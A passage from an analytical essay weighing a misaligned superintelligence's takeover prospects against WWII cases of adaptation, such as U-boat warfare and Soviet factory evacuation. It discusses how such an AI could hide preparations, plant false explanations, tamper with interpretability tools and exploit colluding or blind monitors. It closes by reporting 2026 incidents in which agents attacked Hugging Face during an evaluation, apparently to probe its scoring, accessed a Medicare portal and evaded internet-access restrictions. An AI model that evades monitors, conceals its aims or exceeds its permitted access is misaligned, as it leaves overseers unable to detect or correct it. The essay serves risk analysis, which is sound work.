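An AI's position would also give it opportunities that the Axis never had. German agents in Britain ended up under British control, but companies and governments willingly let AI systems read their messages and work on their software. An AI with that access could learn a great deal about its opponents without stealing anything.

A superintelligence could also increase its numbers very quickly. A child takes about 18 years to grow old enough to be a soldier, but a new copy of a model needs only storage and enough chips to run on. By June 2025 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If eight such chips could do the work of a hundred people, as Binder's very uncertain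 estimate roughly implies, the June 2025 site could have done the work of nearly 4 million.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) that numbers like these could be dangerous even if each AI were no more capable than a person. AI systems could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would have the advantage if they coordinated. His argument depends on the unity that Barnett doubts, and the AI systems would still have to gain control of those resources.

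Being useful would protect an AI, and Germany had no such protection. The Allies could blockade Germany without closing their own hospitals or banks. In another study for RAND, Vermeer considers how people might fight an AI that had spread across computer networks. Shutting down the internet would badly disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't stop the AI completely. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but its effect on the AI would be very uncertain, and it could wreck infrastructure that people need and risk a nuclear war.

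To keep these advantages, though, a misaligned AI would have to go on doing good work for the people it opposed. Shulman calls its position "astonishingly difficult" for this reason. If people asked it to design defences against an AI revolt, its designs would have to look good to the people checking them. No human conspirators have had to work under such close and constant evaluation.

### When the dependence is greatest

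Material limits would constrain an AI most at the beginning, while it relied on a few large sites and on millions of people to supply them. Shulman expects this vulnerability to encourage secrecy. An AI that expected a successor to replace it soon might have to act anyway, when its opponents could most easily stop it.

The limit would loosen as AI systems came to need fewer people. Cotra thinks the number of people needed matters a great deal for judging the danger. While it is in the tens of millions, an AI needs the cooperation of much of the economy. If it fell to a few thousand, the AI might need only a small group of people who were willing to help or whom it could threaten. She proposes mapping every step of AI production and tracking each year how many people it takes.

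Robots could reduce that number and give an AI physical force. RAND warns that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leave the rest to a person, which would keep AI dependent on people even as output grew. He would take a rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong.

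## Whether opponents' adaptation would still be a limit

If robots and other AI systems took over the work that keeps AI running, a superintelligence would depend less on people, but people could still adapt to what it did. Adaptation is a change in methods, equipment or organisation that cancels an opponent's advantage. The response time is how long it takes to produce a working countermeasure after the opponent first uses that advantage. Germany won many of its early victories with methods its enemies had not yet learned to counter, and its advantage faded as they learned.

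### Submarines and convoys

In the Battle of the Atlantic (1939–1945), German submarines (U-boats) tried to cut off Britain by sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. In *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, a report for the US Navy, Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) describe the campaign as a "continual interplay of measures and countermeasures" and write that no other conclusion about it stayed valid for long.

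Within days of the outbreak of war, the British began grouping merchant ships into convoys with naval escorts. The escorts carried asdic, an early form of sonar that could find a submerged U-boat. In the summer of 1940 the U-boats began attacking at night on the surface, where asdic could not detect them. The British responded by fitting radar to some escorts, organising the escorts into permanent groups and spreading the convoys over more routes. In March 1941 Germany lost its three most successful U-boat commanders.

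That summer the U-boats began to hunt in "wolf packs". The first to find a convoy followed it and called in others to help overwhelm the escorts. The British started escorting convoys all the way across the ocean, and the US Navy joined in from September. After the United States entered the war, the U-boats moved to the American coast, where many ships still sailed alone. The Allies lost 140 ships in June 1942, but convoys and air patrols drove the U-boats out of coastal waters by autumn.

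The table uses figures from the report's closing chapter, *Summary of Antisubmarine Warfare World War II*. They cover the whole world and include Italian and Japanese submarines.

| Period | Shipping sunk by submarines each month (thousand tons) | Submarines lost each month | Merchant ships sunk for each submarine lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 to June 1940 | 106 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| July 1940 to March 1941 | 224 | 3.1 | 13.5 |
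| April to December 1941 | 175 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| January to September 1942 | 508 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| October 1942 to June 1943 | 394 | 19.9 | 3.4 |
| July 1943 to May 1944 | 105 | 23.0 | 0.8 |
| June 1944 to April 1945 | 57 | 24.4 | 0.4 |

The figures in the last column rose when the Germans began attacking at night on the surface, and again when they reached the American coast. They fell each time the Allies found an effective countermeasure, and collapsed in 1943.

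The collapse began in the middle of the North Atlantic, where the U-boats had gathered because land-based aircraft could not reach them. In March 1943 they sank 107 ships worldwide, including 20 from two convoys that ran into a pack of about 40 U-boats. The Allies covered this area with just over 30 very-long-range aircraft and with small aircraft carriers that sailed with the convoys. In early May another pack of about 40 attacked convoy ONS 5, which had around 30 ships and eight escorts. The pack sank 12 ships in a day. The following night, in fog, the escorts repelled about 24 attacks without losing a ship, and they sank at least five U-boats during the battle. *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*, another chapter of the report, counts 44 submarines sunk in May, almost twice the previous monthly record. In June the U-boats sank only 20 ships, none of them in the north-west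 Atlantic.

Historians disagree about what turned the battle. *Numbers are Essential* attributes the sudden change to reinforcements. The Allies freed enough ships for six new support groups by suspending the Arctic convoys to Russia and reducing the escorts for North Africa. In their 1946 report, Sternhell and Thorndike credit leadership, tactics and quick action as much as numbers and better weapons. They say little about codebreaking, which was still secret at the time. The two explanations are compatible, since the Allies sent the reinforcements in response to the crisis but could do so only because they had ships to spare elsewhere.

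Germany could also have used its submarines better. British naval analysts worried at the time that U-boats would fire salvos of torpedoes into large, dense convoys from a distance, instead of slipping inside them one by one. In *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) simulated this tactic and found that it would have made the U-boats much more successful in the winter of 1942–43. They think Germany had a chance of a temporary victory that winter, though they do not deny that the Allies would have won in the end. A superintelligence would be less likely to overlook a tactic its opponents had already thought of.

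### How long each side took to respond

The contest over radar was especially one-sided. In June 1942 British aircraft with radar and searchlights began attacking U-boats at night in the Bay of Biscay. Within a few months the Germans had fitted the U-boats with a receiver, the Metox, that warned of the radar signals, and the aircraft saw far fewer of them. Early in 1943 the Allies introduced radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which the Metox could not detect.

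The German air force captured one of the new sets at Rotterdam in March, and German scientists soon worked out its characteristics. Yet according to Sternhell and Thorndike's chapter *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, the U-boat command did not realise until September that the Allies were using this radar against it. Before then, it first suspected an infrared detector and experimented with special paints, then decided that aircraft were homing in on radiation from the Metox receiver and banned its use. Receivers that worked well against the new radar did not enter service until April 1944.

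The Allies responded much faster to the acoustic torpedo, which steers towards the noise of a ship's propellers. U-boats first used it successfully on 19 September 1943 and sank three escorts in a single convoy battle. Gregory, in *Surface Ships defences*, says that a countermeasure was available within two weeks, in the form of a noise-making device that an escort towed to attract the torpedo. Weapons and Warfare's *The Magnetic Mine* gives 16 days and says the response was fast because the Americans were developing their own acoustic torpedo and had already been thinking about how to stop one. Both sources are enthusiasts' websites, but the Navy report's chapter on this period, *Aircraft Defeat U-boats Attempted Come-back and Force Adoption of Maximum Submergence*, confirms that the torpedo had very little success in October. According to Gregory, German records show 77 hits from 464 torpedoes,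 or about one in six.

| New advantage | First use | Working countermeasure | Approximate response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night attacks on the surface | Summer 1940 | March 1941 | 8 months |
| Attacks off the American coast | January 1942 | Autumn 1942 | 9 months |
| Radar and searchlights on aircraft | June 1942 | Autumn 1942 | 3 months |
| Wolf packs beyond the range of aircraft | October 1942 | May 1943 | 7 months |
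| 10-centimetre radar | Early 1943 | April 1944 | More than a year |
| Acoustic torpedo | September 1943 | October 1943 | 2 weeks |

### Moving Soviet industry

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Two days later the Soviet government set up a council to move people and industry out of Germany's reach. Workers took factories apart, loaded the machines onto trains and reassembled them in the Volga region, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia, sometimes before the new buildings had roofs. According to official Soviet figures, the country moved 1,523 enterprises between July and November, and the whole evacuation took about 1.5 million railway wagonloads.

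One of the largest tank factories moved from Kharkov in Ukraine to Nizhny Tagil in the Urals. It assembled its first tanks there in December, mostly from parts it had brought from Kharkov. Some of Kharkov's engine-making equipment went to a plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), which was building more than 20 engines a day in 1942. The Soviet Union made about 6,600 tanks in 1941 and more than 24,000 in 1942.

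This caused the country great hardship. By official figures, industrial output halved between June and November 1941. Harrison estimates that national output fell by a third during the invasion and that living standards at their lowest were about 40 per cent below the prewar level. Allied aid added only about 5 per cent to Soviet resources in 1942. The extra weapons came mainly from moving people and materials out of civilian work, and from a large rise in output per arms worker.

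Harrison also asks why people kept working for the state. In his model, each citizen serves the war effort or steals from it, whichever benefits them more. Those who expect defeat have an extra reason to steal, because they may keep what they take under the new rulers. An economy can therefore collapse when too many people think the war is lost, even if its factories still work.

The Soviet response had also started long before the invasion. Soviet leaders remembered how the Russian economy had collapsed in the First World War, and from the late 1920s they built up heavy industry partly to keep that from happening again. Some of the new steelworks were in the Urals, so the evacuated factories had metal close by.

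### What adaptation needs

These cases suggest four conditions for successful adaptation:

- **The defender survives the first blow.** The Soviet Union lost enormous armies in 1941 but had room to retreat. The French army defended itself better in June 1940 than in May, but by then it had lost many of its best divisions.
- **The defender notices the advantage and works out what it is.** The U-boat command knew it was losing submarines in 1943, but for months it did not know why.
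- **The response arrives before the next advantage does.** By the time Germany had good receivers for 10-centimetre radar, the Allies were already introducing sets that used 3 centimetres.
- **The defender has tools that the attacker does not control.** The U-boat command radioed its orders in a cipher that the British could read for long periods. German investigators looked into the cipher more than once and concluded that it was secure.

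Whether a lead lasts depends largely on how long opponents take to answer each advantage compared with the interval between new ones. If opponents always take time *R* to respond and a new advantage appears every *T*, the average number of unanswered advantages is *R*/*T*.

Suppose an attacker finds a new advantage every six months, and each one doubles its effectiveness until the defender answers it. If the defender always takes 18 months, the attacker soon has three unanswered advantages at any time, which make it eight times as effective. Under Lanchester's square law, that would let it match a force about 2.8 times its size. Now suppose the defender learns from experience and answers each advantage three months faster than the one before.

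| Month | Attacker's effectiveness if the response always takes 18 months | If each response is three months faster than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 8 | 4 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 |
| 36 | 8 | 1 |

The two columns are identical for the first 18 months, so neither side could tell during that time whether the lead would last. By month 36, the faster defender has a countermeasure ready before the attacker uses its new advantage. The Allies nearly managed this against the acoustic torpedo.

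The example assumes that a countermeasure cancels an advantage completely, which seldom happens. In late 1943 the Germans introduced an early, crude receiver for 10-centimetre radar. It reduced aircraft's night sightings of U-boats in the Bay of Biscay by at most 69 per cent. An attacker with many advantages could still be well ahead even if each one were partly countered.

### A decisive first move

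Response times do not matter if the defender cannot recover from the first blow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people would have no chance against a superintelligence (reviewed for Lawfare in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army, partly because a superintelligence might use science that people have not yet discovered. The cavalry could not have adapted during the battle, however brave or well led it was.

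The decisive move might not involve a battle. In the hidden takeover Carl Shulman described to Patel, people might learn they had lost control only when their largely automated army did not obey an order.

But a decisive first move has to work the first time. Japanese pilots practised for months before they attacked Pearl Harbor. They sank or damaged all eight battleships there, but the American aircraft carriers were at sea and the fuel stores survived. One of those carriers, the *Enterprise*, helped sink the Japanese carriers at Midway six months later.

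An AI could test parts of its plan and simulate the rest, but it could not rehearse a world takeover without revealing it. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar argument against relying on safety tests, comparing a superintelligence to a spacecraft that has to survive near Mars after its engineers have tested it only on Earth. The AI's plan would have the same problem, because the AI would never have seen how billions of people react to a real attempt.

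Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of working. The whole plan then has only a 60 per cent chance of working. A superintelligence would probably prepare backups, and one independent backup for each step would raise the chance to 98 per cent. But people might discover the preparations and stop the plan. If each of the ten original preparations carried a 2 per cent risk of this, the chance of success without backups would be 49 per cent. Adding ten backups with the same risk would raise it to only 65 per cent, because there would be twice as many preparations to discover.

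These numbers are invented, and a superintelligence might do far better on each step. But the numbers show why even a very capable system might prefer a series of smaller, less visible moves, which would give people time to respond if they noticed them.

### Attacks that nobody recognises

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument with a story about an AI called Sable. Sable secretly copies itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a plague that lasts for years, during which it becomes a true superintelligence. People survive the initial attack and have plenty of time to respond, but they never identify their opponent. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers.

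Kraus finds this implausible. In the story, the company that builds Sable does no real safety testing, although the system can already solve the most famous problem in mathematics. Kraus expects that people would be on their guard by then because of earlier disruptions, such as job losses, scams and terrorist attacks that use AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity is bad at responding to shocks.

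The history of radar partly supports their reply. The U-boat command had strong reason to find out why it was losing submarines, and Germany held a captured radar set, yet the command took six months to connect the set with the losses. Identifying the radar took about eight months in all, and the Germans then needed about seven more to get good receivers into service. An AI that planted false explanations could make the identification take much longer.

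Concealment can turn a weak lead into a lasting one. If an attacker finds a new advantage every six months and the defender needs three months to build each countermeasure, the attacker is ahead only half the time. If concealment means the defender also needs 15 months to work out what is happening, the attacker always has three advantages that the defender has not yet countered, despite finding new ones no faster than before.

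However, an attacker often has to give up some of an advantage to keep it secret. The British did not always act on the German messages they read. Before attacking a convoy, they sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft over it so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it. An AI that wanted people to keep trusting it would face the same trade-off, since benefiting too often or too easily might lead someone to investigate.

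### How much faster an AI could move

Computer chips switch much faster than neurons fire, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could therefore think thousands of times faster than a person. This would shorten the interval between new advantages by a much smaller factor, because physical trials and production would still take time. Suppose people need 12 months to develop a new weapon, eight for thinking and four for physical trials and production. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about six hours but would still need the four months. Opponents who took 12 months to respond to each new weapon would then face three unanswered weapons at a time instead of one.

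That is a serious lead, but it comes from being three times as fast, not a thousand. The lead would be smaller still if the AI had to use slow factories or wait for other people's deliveries. Germany had this problem with the Type XXI submarine, whose high underwater speed might have given Germany back the advantage. Because of production difficulties and the country's collapse, no Type XXI carried out an operational patrol against the Allies.

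Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence could avoid much of this delay. In biochemistry, for example, they expect it to use advanced simulations and to learn much more than people have from existing data. They think it could also design with margins wide enough to tolerate any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could save a lot of time, but he doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like self-replicating microscopic factories, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

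An AI could also choose methods that need very little equipment. Shulman expects an early takeover attempt to favour these, and he emphasises cyberattacks most. The four months of trials and production might then shrink to hours. Defenders can write a software fix quickly too, but many organisations take weeks or months to install one. An AI's lead over human defenders would therefore probably be largest in computer networks and smaller wherever it had to build something.

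### Defenders with AI of their own

People could respond faster than they could alone if they had capable AI systems to search for signs of an attack, work out its cause and design countermeasures. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could continuously review a more advanced system's memory, messages and other output. He also thinks there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appeared, and that many of them might oppose a takeover by any single AI.

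Yudkowsky and Soares object that people would not know how to steer these agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and exclude people. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that it might not have to be perfect to prevent large-scale collusion.

The value of AI defenders depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If each monitoring system had a 50 per cent chance of noticing a hostile plan, five that failed independently would catch it 97 per cent of the time, while five with the same blind spots would catch it only half the time. If there were also a 10 per cent chance that all the monitors secretly sided with the attacker, adding more monitors could not raise the chance of detection above 90 per cent. People would need some checks that did not rely on AI, or monitors with very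 different origins.

Those checks would also have to run on computers the AI had not taken over. Shulman points out that the tools for studying an AI's internal workings, and any lie detector researchers might develop, are software too, so an AI that controlled the computers could change their results. He therefore regards losing these software controls as the point to watch for, even though it might come long before any physical attack.

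People could also lose the benefit of reliable tools by distrusting them. U-boat captains were so afraid of the Allies detecting signals from the U-boats' own equipment that they distrusted even an improved receiver that radiated much less. When the Allies heard about the German receiver for 10-centimetre radar, several of their squadrons made a similar mistake and switched their radar off completely, although they would have found more U-boats with it on. A misaligned AI might similarly benefit from casting doubt on the systems people used against it.

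### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 provide some evidence of how quickly people notice and respond when AI systems overstep their limits. The systems involved were not superintelligent, and the incidents do not show them trying to gain power.

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation, according to its August technical report on the incident. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

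An earlier incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the agent gained access. So response times varied greatly even between two incidents involving the same company in the same summer. One likely reason is that Hugging Face noticed the July attack and made it public, which gave OpenAI something to investigate.

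Finding the cause did not solve the problem. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in another training run got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had paused training of its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards, as the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

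The wider response included a letter from employees and two government steps. On 25 September the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On 29 September, 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Neither government step had been tested in a crisis by early October.

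These responses were faster than most in the Battle of the Atlantic, but the conditions were much easier. The damage was limited, the companies involved could investigate freely, and OpenAI could stop training because it still controlled its computers. A misaligned superintelligence would have good reason to take away that control before it did anything people would notice.
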